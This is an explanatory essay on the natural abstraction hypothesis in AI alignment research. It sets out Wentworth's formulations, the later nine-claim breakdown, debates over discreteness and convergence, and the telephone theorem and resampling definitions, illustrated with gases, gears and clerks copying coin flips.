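# The natural abstraction hypothesis: its competing formulations, and whether one human concept is one abstraction or several

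## What an abstraction is and what the hypothesis says

The natural abstraction hypothesis is, roughly, the conjecture that there are only a limited number of good ways to summarise a physical system, and that people, machines and perhaps aliens will tend to settle on the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want), published the standard statement of it in April 2021. Researchers have since debated it mostly on online alignment forums rather than in journals, and they have not always meant the same thing by the name.

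### A gas in a box

Suppose a sealed 25-litre box holds one mole of gas, about 6 × 10²³ molecules. A full classical description needs three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, so roughly 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers. Nobody outside the box has these numbers or, for almost any purpose, needs them. An engineer checking whether the lid will hold can use the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, to calculate the pressure P from three numbers: the volume V, the amount of gas n in moles and the temperature T in kelvin. R is a constant of about 8.314. At 300 kelvin the pressure is 1 × 8.314 × 300 / 0.025, or about 100,000 pascals, close to that of ordinary air.

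The usual explanation for this is chaos, which *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* illustrates by treating the molecules as billiard balls. A tiny error in one ball's position changes the angle at which it leaves its next collision, and the error grows with every bounce. Soon the ball's location depends on digits of its starting position that are too far down the decimal expansion for any instrument to measure, so predictions about individual balls become guesses. The total energy remains predictable because collisions only transfer energy between balls, and the number of balls and the volume of the box also stay fixed. The post concludes that a superintelligence would make the same predictions about this gas as a human physicist, because its instruments also have finite precision and both can rely only on the conserved quantities.

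That conclusion depends on whether the billiard-ball model is a good one and whether the gas has had time to settle. For example, someone who has just let gas in through a valve in one corner needs to know where it entered.

### Abstraction, concept, word, latent variable, ontology

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps some information about it and discards the rest. Wentworth's *Public Static* describes abstraction in terms of a detailed model, a set of questions (called queries) and a smaller model that keeps just enough information to answer them. For a gas, the detailed model covers the molecules and the forces between them, the queries are about properties such as pressure, and the smaller model holds temperature, volume and number of particles. Similarly, a street map of New York leaves out potholes and building facades but can still be used to find the shortest route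 from Times Square to Central Park.

Wentworth points out a hole in this definition himself. If the questions can be whatever the summary happens to answer, then anything is an abstraction of anything. A list of the velocities of every tenth molecule would qualify. His repair is to fix the questions beforehand as questions about things "far away", meaning things that interact with the system only through many noisy variables in between. Write X for the system, f(X) for the summary and Y for something far away. The summary is good enough when

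P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

that is, when someone who knows the summary predicts Y as well as someone who knows everything about X. A *natural* abstraction is one that many different minds would come to use. Temperature is a good candidate for that. The list of velocities isn't.

A concept is what a person uses to sort things or reason about them. Concepts and abstractions can each exist without the other. Gases conserved energy long before any physicist had the concept of energy. Many people have a concept of a ghost, but that concept probably doesn't summarise anything in the world.

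A concept is also distinct from the word that names it. "Sofa" and "couch" are two words for one concept, while "bank" is one word for two. The distinction matters for minds without language. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) notes that researchers have asked whether animals and infants have concepts at all, and now ask the same about AI systems. That would be a strange question if having a concept just meant having the word.

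A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what people do observe. Suppose two thermometers at opposite ends of a box of gas read 300.1 and 299.8. The temperature of the gas is a latent variable that accounts for both readings. A tree is also a latent variable for a brain, which infers the tree from the light that reaches the eye.

An ontology is the set of concepts or variables in which a mind describes the world. A programmer who simulates each molecule of the gas uses an ontology of positions and velocities, while the engineer uses one of pressures and temperatures. Two minds can agree on every observation and still have different ontologies. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents whose models make the same predictions but may use quite different latent variables, and ask when one agent's variables can be translated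 into the other's.

### Measuring information

Three tools from information theory turn up throughout the debate. They are easiest to see with coins.

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two fair coins tossed separately have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

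*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the entropy left in X, on average, once Y is known. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and two clerks in separate rooms each write down the result. Each clerk makes a mistake 10% of the time, and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. The two records then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Before anyone opens the books, the first record has an entropy of 1 bit. For a person who has read the second record it has 0.68 bits. The records share 0.32 bits.

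*Conditional independence* means that two variables carry no information about each other for someone who already knows a third. A person who saw the coin land heads still can't be sure what the first clerk wrote, but reading the second clerk's book no longer helps, since all it could add is news of an unrelated mistake. With A and B for the records and C for the coin,

P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

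or equivalently I(A; B | C) = 0. The coin stands to the two records as the temperature of the gas stands to the two thermometers. *Public Static* extends the pattern to a whole system: the details of any collection of far-apart pieces are independent of one another, given the summaries of those pieces. The exact voltages in two distant parts of a computer chip, for instance, are roughly independent for someone who knows which binary values they represent.

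Learning a third variable can also have the opposite effect and make independent variables dependent. If you toss two fair coins in secret and tell a friend only that they matched, the friend gains one bit of information, but each coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails. The bit is entirely about the relation between the coins, so the friend could now work out either one from the other. Much the same happens to measurements of the gas. An observer's early knowledge of the billiard balls still exists, but it ends up in relations between leading digits and digits too fine to measure, where it can't be used to predict anything.

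*maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* calculates how little information about a function's output remains when a few input bits are unknown. Pick at random a function that takes a million input bits and returns one output bit, and suppose that someone knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits. The outputs for the 2⁵⁰ inputs consistent with this knowledge are like separate coin tosses, and very nearly half of them are 1. The person therefore knows less than 10⁻¹⁵ of a bit about the output. Nearly all functions with many inputs behave this way, and so, roughly, do the later positions of the billiard balls. Total energy is unusual because a coarse measurement of it stays useful.

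### Wentworth's statement of 2021

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) states the hypothesis as two claims. The first is that the physical world "abstracts well", meaning that for most systems, the information relevant far away from the system has many fewer dimensions than the system itself, and these low-dimensional summaries are exactly the high-level objects and concepts that people ordinarily use. The second is that these abstractions are natural, meaning that a wide variety of cognitive architectures (brains, neural networks and anything else that can learn) will learn to reason with approximately the same ones.

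"Dimensions" here means how many numbers the summary takes. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth used the water bottle in front of him as an example. It contains roughly a mole of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid.

He described the hypothesis as an empirical claim and said that the tools to test it did not exist yet. He hoped to build a sort of thermometer for abstractions, an algorithm that would find the abstractions in a given environment and present them in a standard format. One could then run it on the real world and see whether it found things like trees and cars. In the June 2026 discussion under *A Test Suite for Concepts*, the convergence of different minds on the same concepts was still a hope that somebody would eventually work out how to test.

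### The problem behind it

Wentworth motivated the 2021 project with a problem about human values that he had described in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). An AI system might try to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country she rarely hears about. She ranks that world as high as the others if no picture shows the genocide. If a few pictures show mass graves, probably through news broadcasts, she ranks it low, and the system may conclude that she dislikes seeing genocide in the news.

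The obvious remedy is for the system to care about the real state of the world instead of her estimate of it, but this requires describing that state in terms her values apply to. Her values concern other people, trees and cars, not quantum fields, and people had values long before anyone knew of quantum fields. In the terms above, her values are a function of latent variables in her own model of the world. Some of those variables may correspond to nothing. For example, she may want ghosts to be happy. If the system adopts her model, it inherits her mistakes and predicts badly, but if it uses a better model of its own, the things she cares about may not appear in it. The pointers problem is to say what in the world, or in another mind's model, her latent variables correspond to.

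More predictive power doesn't solve this. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) considers a simulation of a forest that tracks every molecule. The simulation contains all the information about the trees, but nothing in it marks which molecules make up a tree. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, if "tree" summarises the information that is relevant far away, any capable learner with limited memory has a reason to form that same summary, so the person's variable and the machine's variable will be approximately the same. An engineer could then find the variable inside the machine and refer to it.

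Wentworth thought there was already some evidence of this. Across a fair range of designs and datasets, neural networks trained only to predict often contain a single neuron, or a simple direction among a few neurons, that responds to trees. In 2020 he gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of such systems would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values. His main uncertainty was how well the idea carried over from objects, such as trees, to properties of objects, such as people's values.

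### First reasons to believe it

One of Wentworth's arguments starts from how children learn words. A baby who is shown an apple and hears "apple" can learn the word after one or two examples. A rule for what counts as an apple must give a yes or a no for each of the 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. Each labelled example provides at most one bit of information, so a learner with no prior expectations would need around 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies must therefore arrive with, or quickly form, a short list of things that a word could plausibly mean. Wentworth suggested on the AXRP podcast that natural abstractions make up this list.

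The arithmetic establishes that there is a short list, but not where it comes from. Babies and the adults who teach them share a brain design and an evolutionary history, so the list could come from human biology rather than from the world, in which case a machine might have a different one. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, brought up the finding that neural networks can memorise random images with random labels, but take longer to do so than to learn real images with real labels. So networks also learn some groupings more easily than others, though this doesn't establish that they favour the same ones as people.

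Wentworth's other argument comes from the success of science. His *Science in a High-Dimensional World* (2021) imagines early scientists who want to know what determines the speed of a sled on a slope. For all they know, billions of variables matter, such as the angle, the weight, the weather, the phase of the moon, and foxes running through the woods. They experiment and find that the speed comes out the same every time once they control about a dozen. This rules out all the others, because the speed then has no entropy left, like the flip of the two-headed coin, and so has no information to share with any other variable. If the dozen variables only fix the speed to within 1%, the others can only affect the remaining 1%. (The scientists may have held something constant without noticing, such as air pressure, and would find that out only when someone tried a sled in a vacuum.) Wentworth takes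 the existence of such small sufficient sets of variables to be the central empirical finding of science.

This seems to me the better of the two arguments for the claim that the world abstracts well, and it says little about minds.

More than one small set of facts may be sufficient. The sled's speed halfway down the slope, plus a few facts about the lower half, would predict its final speed just as well, and a mind that divided the problem that way would not be mistaken.

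### Two open questions

People use the name "natural abstraction hypothesis" for different claims. Wentworth included information at a distance in his 2021 statement of the hypothesis. On AXRP a year later, he began with the claim that different minds converge on the same abstractions, and brought in distance last, to explain where those abstractions come from. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) reserves the name for the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and treats the mathematical description of those abstractions as a separate hypothesis. A reply under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project update* describes information at a distance as mostly a property of the universe, like the conservation of energy, that hardly depends on an observer. A person could accept that about gases and still doubt that a neural network will think in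 terms of trees. Wentworth split the hypothesis into sub-claims from the start, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

The other question is how many abstractions correspond to a single human concept. Wentworth's claim that the summaries "are exactly" the concepts people use suggests one abstraction per concept. That is easy to believe for the temperature of a gas, but *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes the literature for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. Even physical cases can be awkward. Most people who buy jade have one concept of it, but the stone may be either of two minerals. Filan asked Wentworth about a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that what counts as the summary of the house then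 depends on the direction in which one moves away from it. If "human values" is like the house, an engineer who finds a natural abstraction inside a machine and labels it "human values" may have found only one of several, and would need some way to tell which.

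## The separate claims inside the hypothesis

Wentworth's 2021 post also splits the hypothesis into three claims and proposes a different experiment for each. Abstractability is the claim that low-dimensional summaries can hold all the information about a system that is relevant far away from it. Human-compatibility is the claim that people use these same summaries in everyday thought and language. Both are part of the statement that the world abstracts well. The third claim, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

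For the gas in a box, abstractability is true if the gas affects things outside the box only through its volume, amount and temperature. Human-compatibility is true if engineers think in those quantities. Convergence is true if a neural network trained only to predict the pressure gauge's reading also learns to compute something close to them.

Wentworth wanted to test abstractability by simulating realistic systems in detail and counting how many numbers are needed to carry the information that reaches distant parts. He would then check whether those numbers described objects that a person would recognise. He also planned to train various predictors on the same systems to see whether they used the same summaries. He regarded convergence as the most mathematical of the three claims and hoped to prove theorems about it.

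One reader suggested testing convergence by checking whether different systems make the same predictions and recommend the same actions. Wentworth replied that systems might also agree in this way, but that this was a different claim from his, which was about the systems' internal structures.

### The list of 2023

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner replaced the three claims with nine, partly to state assumptions that the original three left implicit. They checked their understanding with Wentworth before publishing.

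Their claim 0 is that, in our universe, a summary can be far smaller than the system it describes and still predict well. For instance, an engineer can treat a computer chip as a logic circuit and ignore its electrons with very little loss of accuracy. Some version of this claim is uncontroversial.

The next four claims make up what they call the universality hypothesis:

- 1a: There is a relatively small body of information from which most cognitive systems each learn some part. One observer of a rotating gear may track its speed, another its mass and another its temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom.
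- 1b: The abstractions that most cognitive systems use form a roughly discrete set. The gear's rotational velocity and its temperature belong to the set, and arbitrary mixtures of the two don't.
- 1c: General-purpose cognitive systems can in principle learn all the natural abstractions. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will pick it up from very few examples after moving somewhere cold.
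- 1d: Humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class of systems that use natural abstractions. For example, researchers have found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

The other four make up the redundant information hypothesis, which is about how to describe natural abstractions mathematically:

- 2a: Every natural abstraction is a function of redundant information, meaning information that one can recover from many different parts of a system. If a patch of the gear 2 centimetres from the axis moves at 0.2 metres per second, the gear is turning at 0.2 / 0.02 = 10 radians per second. A patch 5 centimetres out moves at 0.5 metres per second and gives the same answer.
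- 2b: Redundant information has an exact definition, either as what survives when one repeatedly redraws parts of the system at random, or as the smallest latent variable that makes the parts independent. For the gear, both definitions should return quantities such as its rotational velocity and leave out the velocity of any single atom.
- 2c: Most information in our universe is not redundant. A 100-gram steel gear contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and a distant patch of the gear reveals almost nothing about how any one of them is jiggling.
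- 2d: The main reasons for this are that physical interactions are local and that noise and chaos destroy most information on its way from one place to another. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is heading, but the movement of each of the cat's hairs never affects the mouse in a way it could predict.

Wentworth told the three authors that he was less confident of 2b than of most of the others.

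Claim 1d is weaker than Wentworth's human-compatibility. It includes humans among the users of natural abstractions, but it doesn't imply that every human concept is one. Someone can accept it and still think that "ghost" or "justice" corresponds to no natural abstraction. It also allows for natural abstractions that no human uses yet.

### Discreteness

Claim 2a runs in one direction only. Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, but not every function of redundant information is a natural abstraction. Write ω for the gear's rotational velocity and T for its temperature. Any patch of the gear reveals both, so any patch also reveals

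ω^α × T^β

for whatever numbers α and β one likes. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the rotational velocity, and the reverse gives the temperature. Setting both to 1 gives their product, and changing α and β smoothly produces a continuous range of summaries in between, each of which keeps slightly different information about the gear.

Suppose one gear turns at 10 radians per second at 300 kelvin and another turns at 12 radians per second at 250 kelvin. A mind that tracked only angular velocity times temperature, ω × T, would get 3,000 for both and couldn't tell them apart. If it tracked ω^1.01 × T instead, it would get about 3,070 and 3,075, and could barely tell them apart with good instruments. Nobody thinks about gears in either way. The discreteness claim is that nearly all minds, not just human ones, would keep velocity and temperature separate.

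Information theory alone doesn't explain why minds would track a gear's angular velocity ω and temperature T separately. A mind that tracked ω × T and ω² × T would know exactly as much, since dividing the second product by the first gives ω. One plausible explanation is that velocity and temperature affect different things. The next gear is affected by this one's velocity, while a hand resting on the housing is affected mostly by temperature, so a mind that needs to predict only one of these effects has a reason to store the two numbers separately. But nobody had turned an explanation like this into a theorem. *Natural Abstractions* points out that the mathematics of the time defined only the total redundant information in a system, not how that information divides into pieces.

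Wentworth uses discreteness to explain how people manage to refer to the same thing. If no natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to another, pointing roughly at one is enough to pick it out. On his view, two people who have seen snow may define it in slightly different words, but they won't have two slightly different intuitive notions of it. If they distinguish several kinds of snow, those finer abstractions will also be separate from one another. A mind's needs and values affect which abstractions it uses, but Wentworth claims they only select from the available set and don't add to it. A tribe on an equatorial island has no use for snow, and aliens who don't care about the surface of the Earth will have no concept of a tree.

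One reader doubted this and compared concepts to a palette of 100 colours chosen to transmit a picture of a dog with as little error as possible. The reader argued that concepts, like the palette, should vary continuously with small changes in a mind's values, learning method, training and senses. Wentworth answered with the example of a scatter of points that fall into six clumps, arranged in two rows of three. Different algorithms will draw the edges of a clump in slightly different places, but they will find six clumps, three columns, two rows or perhaps one big blob, with no continuous range of groupings in between.

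This answer explains how abstractions can be discrete even if minds differ slightly, which Chan, Lang and Jenner also allow for. They expect some ambiguity around each natural abstraction, and require only that it be small enough that the abstractions don't blend into each other. But Wentworth assumes the gaps between the clumps in his picture, so the picture can't answer the objection that the world may not have such gaps, at least for concepts like fairness.

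The scatter of points also has more than one correct description. Someone who refers to "the group on the left" could mean the left-hand column or either of the two clumps in it. These three groups are distinct, so discreteness holds, but the phrase doesn't pick out one of them. None of the nine claims implies that each human concept corresponds to exactly one natural abstraction. Discreteness does imply that there is an answer to whether "jade" stands for one natural abstraction or two. The question would make no sense if natural abstractions formed a continuous range.

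### How the claims can fail separately

The claims aren't fully independent. Discreteness is a claim about the abstractions that minds share, so it has little content if they share none. But some of the claims can be true while others are false, which is easiest to see by considering imaginary worlds.

In one such world, physics abstracts well but different minds form different abstractions. Every object there is like the house with two antennas, but with billions of antennas, each broadcasting a different small signal. Each species has receivers for one signal and depends on it to find food. A species needs only a handful of numbers about each object, so abstractability holds. But no two species need the same numbers, and all the signals together carry about as much information as the objects themselves, so there is no small body of information for minds to share.

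Polynesian navigation is a milder example from Earth. Traditional navigators travel between two islands by imagining a third and following its position relative to the stars. Western anthropologists, who were used to maps drawn from above, had great trouble understanding this. Some mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, even though it sometimes doesn't exist. Two quite different ways of thinking about a voyage worked for the same sea and stars. But outsiders eventually corrected their mistake, as one would expect if general-purpose minds can learn one another's abstractions (1c).

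*Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical essay from November 2024, starts from a version of the hypothesis that makes two claims in one sentence. The first is that low-dimensional summaries useful for prediction exist, and the second is that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on them. If different observers have reason to summarise the same thing differently, that is a problem for the second claim but not the first.

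Minds could also converge on a set of concepts that excludes the human ones. Suppose every machine and alien sorts surfaces by the full spectrum of light they reflect. Human eyes have only three kinds of cone cell, so two paints with different spectra can look identical to a person. The human concept of green would then group surfaces that every other mind separates. Convergence would hold without human-compatibility, at least for colours. A reader of Wentworth's 2021 post thought something similar was more likely for justice than for trees, because people's ideas of justice depend on inherited social instincts with a long and partly accidental history.

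This second world is hard to maintain once people are part of the environment. A machine that predicts which paints people will buy needs to know which ones look the same to them. Wentworth agreed that when influential agents use an otherwise unnatural concept, the concept can become natural, because it then helps predict things far away. The machine would therefore have a model of human colour categories, though it might still use different categories for everything else.

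Now suppose that on some planet every form of plant between grass and redwoods is equally common. Every mind there keeps track of how tall and how woody a plant is, and has some concept for the tall, woody ones. But builders care about trunks thick enough for beams, birds about branches high enough for nests, and travellers about shade, so each draws the line in a slightly different place. All these minds share roughly the same abstractions, but the abstractions blend into each other. A traveller could see a thousand examples of what a builder calls a tree and still not know exactly which concept she meant.

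Even a shared and discrete set of abstractions would not guarantee that people and machines understand each other, because each might use a part of the set that the other can't learn. According to *Natural Abstractions*, Charlie Steiner, another writer on alignment, has speculated that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for them to be useful, and that AI systems may not learn enough of them.

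The redundant information hypothesis can also fail while universality holds. One reader asked about the number three, using the example of a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor of a room. Almost any intelligent mind can count them, but nobody can learn from the rug alone that there are three objects. If "three" is a natural abstraction, as it seems to be, either something other than redundancy makes it natural or the redundancy lies elsewhere, perhaps across many different groups of three things. Chan, Lang and Jenner acknowledge that the theory doesn't directly cover mathematical abstractions.

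### Evidence and theorems

The claims have different subjects, so different findings would count against them. The table also gives the state of the theorems in March 2023.

| Claim | What it is about | What would count against it | Support from a theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: good summaries exist | The world | Many ordinary systems that no small summary can predict | None on how small the summaries are |
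| 1a: minds draw on a small common body of information | Learners | Capable systems that predict the same things using unrelated internal variables | None |
| 1b: natural abstractions are discrete | Learners and the world | Different minds using points all along a continuous range, such as mixtures of ω and T | None |
| 1c: general minds can learn them all | Learners | A simple abstraction that machines use and people can't learn from any number of examples | None |
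| 1d: humans and machine-learning models use them | Learners | Capable models that get by without anything like "tree" | None |
| 2a: they are functions of redundant information | How a definition fits learners | An abstraction that most minds use but that separate parts of a system don't reveal | Partial and informal |
| 2b: redundancy has an exact definition | A definition | Proposed definitions that disagree, or that return things no mind uses | Partial and informal |
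| 2c: most information is not redundant | The world | Measurements in which distant parts of a system reveal most of its details | None |
| 2d: locality, noise and chaos are the reason | The world | Systems with little noise or chaos whose details still fail to spread | Indirect, and only for infinite distances |

The claims about learners are harder to test than the table suggests. One reader of the 2023 post complained that the hypothesis covers only "most" cognitive systems, so a believer can dismiss any two systems that fail to share an abstraction as exceptions. To rule this out, someone would have to specify the class of systems in advance. Wentworth's candidate at the time was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which is meant to include both brains and neural networks but is still quite vague.

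Evidence can support one claim without bearing on another. In a follow-up to his 2021 post, Wentworth generated random networks of variables and looked at pairs of distant regions with 110 variables each. Between 3 and 10 numbers, depending on how one counts, carried the information between the two regions. This is some evidence for abstractability but none for human-compatibility, because nobody has everyday concepts for pieces of a random network. A commenter questioned abstractability, arguing that the social sciences rarely find the short lists of sufficient variables that physics does. If so, abstractability may be weakest for the subjects closest to human values.

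*Natural Abstractions* describes the evidence from neural networks as mixed. Image-recognition networks trained separately often develop similar circuits and strongly correlated neurons. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, who trained networks on small algebra problems, found that networks with the same design learned different representations in different orders, even when they saw the data in the same sequence. This result counts against strong forms of universality but doesn't affect the claims about physics.

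None of the theorems available in 2023 was about learners. Chan, Lang and Jenner fully proved two results that Wentworth had sketched. The telephone theorem describes what remains of a message after it passes through an infinitely long chain of variables, and the other restricts the form of the probability distribution when a small summary of a sparsely connected system exists. Neither implies that evolution or training will lead a mind to any particular abstraction. Chan, Lang and Jenner wanted a selection theorem for that, meaning a proof that systems under a given kind of selection develop a given property, but nobody had one.

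Informal arguments supported claim 2a. Both the information that survives at a distance and the smallest latent variable that makes the parts independent seem to be functions of redundant information. The three authors found it promising that separate guesses about what makes a good abstraction were related in this way. But they warned that the theorems were not significant evidence for most of the nine claims, and that intuition, examples and experiments were better grounds for believing them.

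They disagreed with Wentworth most directly over abstractability. He had written that this claim was "now basically proven", while admitting that he hadn't yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. They replied that the summary's low dimension is what the claim asserts.

Wentworth conceded the point in his reply to the post, saying he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim. His theorem indicated that only exactly conserved quantities survive over long distances, and he had assumed from his intuitions about physics that there would be few of them. He now thought that assumption was arguably not true in general. He also agreed that most of the other claims lacked theorems, but defended his informal style, saying it was too early to know which formal definitions were right. He said he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that the details he was still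 unsure of were the ones where it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing.

In a later review of the post, one of its three authors was "quite proud" of the breakdown into claims. The reviewer thought it was clearer than anything written before and made it easier to see which claims were obvious, which were daring and which had theorems behind them. Wentworth seemed mostly to accept it, the reviewer added. The reviewer was less sure that the post had been useful. Researchers seemed to be discussing natural abstractions much less than in 2023, perhaps because Wentworth was writing less about them and people were more excited about other research directions. The reviewer also regretted not stating the main disagreement more plainly. The exchange with Wentworth had revealed few specific disagreements, but from his writing he still seemed far more optimistic about the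 whole project than the reviewer was.

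## Abstractions as information that survives distance or resampling

By early 2023, Wentworth had tried three mathematical definitions of an abstraction. He started with information at a distance, moved to redundant information in February 2022, and added minimal latent variables that December.

### Information at a distance

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and it usually comes out garbled at the far end. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) models the whole world as a game of this kind. For example, the temperature of a toaster reaches a thermometer across the kitchen through many layers of air, each of which directly affects only its neighbours. Random draughts destroy information about the toaster's temperature along the way. The air near the thermometer is also cooler than the toaster, but this alone loses no information, because someone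 who knows how much cooler it is can correct for the difference.

Suppose again that clerks record the result of a fair coin flip, but only the first clerk sees the coin. The second clerk copies the first clerk's record, the third copies the second's, and so on. Each clerk, including the first, has a 10% chance of writing down the wrong result. The first record carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin, the second 0.32, the tenth 0.008 and the twentieth 0.0001. Now suppose the first clerk also flips a second fair coin to choose between red and black ink, and every later clerk matches the ink without fail. The twentieth record still carries the whole bit about the second coin, as does every record after it.

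The theorem is about any chain of variables X0, X1, X2 and so on in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. As a summary of Xt it uses

ft(Xt) = P(X0 | Xt),

which is the set of probabilities that someone who knows Xt would give to the possible values of X0. A person who reads "heads" in red ink in the twentieth record would give a probability of about 50.6% to heads and 100% to red. The theorem has two parts:

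- The summary predicts X0 as well as the whole of Xt does: P(X0 | Xt) = P(X0 | ft(Xt)).
- As t grows, ft(Xt) converges to a limit, f∞.

The first part is true almost by definition. The proof of the second starts from the fact that copying can't add information about the original, so the mutual information I(X0; Xt) never rises along the chain. It can't fall below zero either, so if it was finite to begin with, it must approach some limit. Pick any small number ε. Beyond some point in the chain, less than ε remains to be lost, so for any variable Xs that comes after Xt,

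I(X0; Xt | Xs) = I(X0; Xt) − I(X0; Xs) < ε.

Someone who has read the later record therefore learns almost nothing more about the coins from the earlier one. The two records must then lead to nearly the same probabilities for X0, so the summary has almost stopped changing.

Wentworth concluded that information travels far only if some quantity stays the same from one layer to the next. He called such quantities deterministic constraints. For a gas in a box, the layers are snapshots of the molecules at successive times, and the conserved quantities are energy, volume and number of molecules. He wanted an algorithm that could find abstractions, and comparing neighbouring layers takes far less computation than directly calculating how much information distant parts of a large system carry about each other. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), he wrote that this earlier result had been the main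 foundation of his mathematics for about a year and a half.

The constraints don't have to hold exactly at any finite step, which Wentworth called the theorem's "big loophole". In his example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a third and throws the third away. Then she cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Suppose a typical cut is off by 1 millimetre. If she made only one copy each time, the error would typically reach about 10 millimetres after 100 copies. With doubling, the average length of the current pieces is typically off by 0.71 millimetres after one round and 0.87 after two, and the typical error never exceeds 1 millimetre. The average therefore preserves some information about the original string forever, even though the averages of two successive rounds have zero probability of being exactly equal. The differences shrink, and the tenth average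 typically differs from the ninth by about 0.03 millimetres. Wentworth's project update of September 2021 left this out of its summary of the theorem, so a reader could easily think that only exactly conserved quantities survive.

One reader called the mathematics "pretty tautological", since it amounts to observing that a person can keep P(X0 | Xt) instead of Xt and that nobody can go on losing information forever. The summary is a probability distribution, and the theorem doesn't identify it with a simpler quantity such as temperature. The same reader noticed that the theorem describes what increasingly distant layers reveal about one fixed original, but that to justify remembering only a summary of the toaster, one would need a single summary that predicts many different distant things.

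A more serious problem is that the theorem doesn't imply the summary is small. If every clerk copied a thousand-page book without a mistake, the theorem would still hold, but the summary would have to distinguish every possible book. Living things come fairly close to copying this accurately. An *E. coli* bacterium has about 4.6 million letters of DNA and makes roughly one copying mistake per thousand divisions, so nearly all of those letters persist for thousands of generations.

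Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, which he conceded to Chan, Lang and Jenner in 2023 was a mistake. His slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* instead present low dimension as an empirical finding that holds if one picks the right chunks of the world to summarise. This is more defensible, but it means that the theorem does not support the claim that the world abstracts well.

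The infinite limit is also a poor match for everyday abstractions. A gear's rotational velocity matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out that information long before it could reach another galaxy. A useful version of the theorem would need to apply at some finite distance, and its results would depend on the scale chosen. Wentworth agreed with this criticism and said the finite case was harder than he had expected.

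### Redundant information

The summary in the telephone theorem depends on the choice of layers. For the house with two antennas, layers running outward along one beam carry *The Simpsons*, and layers along the other carry heart rates. Wentworth's second definition does not require layers. It starts from the observation that people can learn what pencils are made of from almost any pencil, and can then predict what almost any other pencil is made of.

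Suppose a system has parts X1, X2, …, Xn with a known joint probability distribution. The procedure, called resampling, is as follows:

1. Draw a starting value for every part.
2. Pick one part at random and throw away its value.
3. Draw a new value for that part from its distribution given the current values of all the other parts.
4. Go back to step 2, and repeat many times.

Statisticians use the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the samples to quickly become independent of the starting values, whereas Wentworth was interested in the information about those values that persists. If X stands for all the starting values and X∞ for the values after a very large number of redraws, the amount of redundant information is the mutual information I(X; X∞).

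For instance, suppose each part is one person's genome. If we replace one genome with a new one drawn based on the others, it will match them wherever they all agree. If 10% of the others have a certain mutation, the new genome will have it with a probability of about 10%. Repeated resampling preserves the shared sequence but soon erases the record of who had which mutation. Similarly, if the parts are small patches of a spinning gear, a new patch will rotate at the same rate as the rest, but its atoms will jiggle differently.

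Repeated resampling preserves all the information only if the copies are perfect. Suppose the parts are a coin and one clerk's record of it, redrawn alternately. If the clerk never makes mistakes, each redraw restores the original value, and the result survives forever. If the clerk makes mistakes 10% of the time, each new value has a 10% chance of disagreeing with the value that determined it. The redraws then lose information exactly as the line of clerks does, and only 0.0001 bits remain after twenty redraws.

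More copies slow the loss. Suppose 10,000 people measure a stick, each with a typical error of 1 millimetre, and each round of resampling redraws the stick's length and then all the measurements. The redrawn length will differ from the average measurement by about 0.01 millimetres, and redrawing the measurements moves their average by about another 0.01. These steps go in random directions, so after 100 rounds the length has drifted by only about 0.14 millimetres. After a million rounds it has drifted by about 14 millimetres, and the measurements contain much less information about the original stick.

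Taken literally, the definition implies that a finite system has no redundant information if every combination of values has some chance of occurring, because enough redraws will always erase the starting point. Wentworth responded by considering systems with infinitely many parts, but then the order of the limits matters. The length of the stick survives if the number of measurements goes to infinity first, and disappears if the number of redraws does. He acknowledged skipping over this and hoped a mathematician would tidy it up.

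The definition can also count too much information as redundant. In a system where every variable appears exactly twice and the pairs are independent, each copy can be restored from the other after resampling, so all the information counts as redundant even though none of it appears in more than two places. Resampling several variables at a time would fix this case, but nobody had a principled way to choose how many in a finite system.

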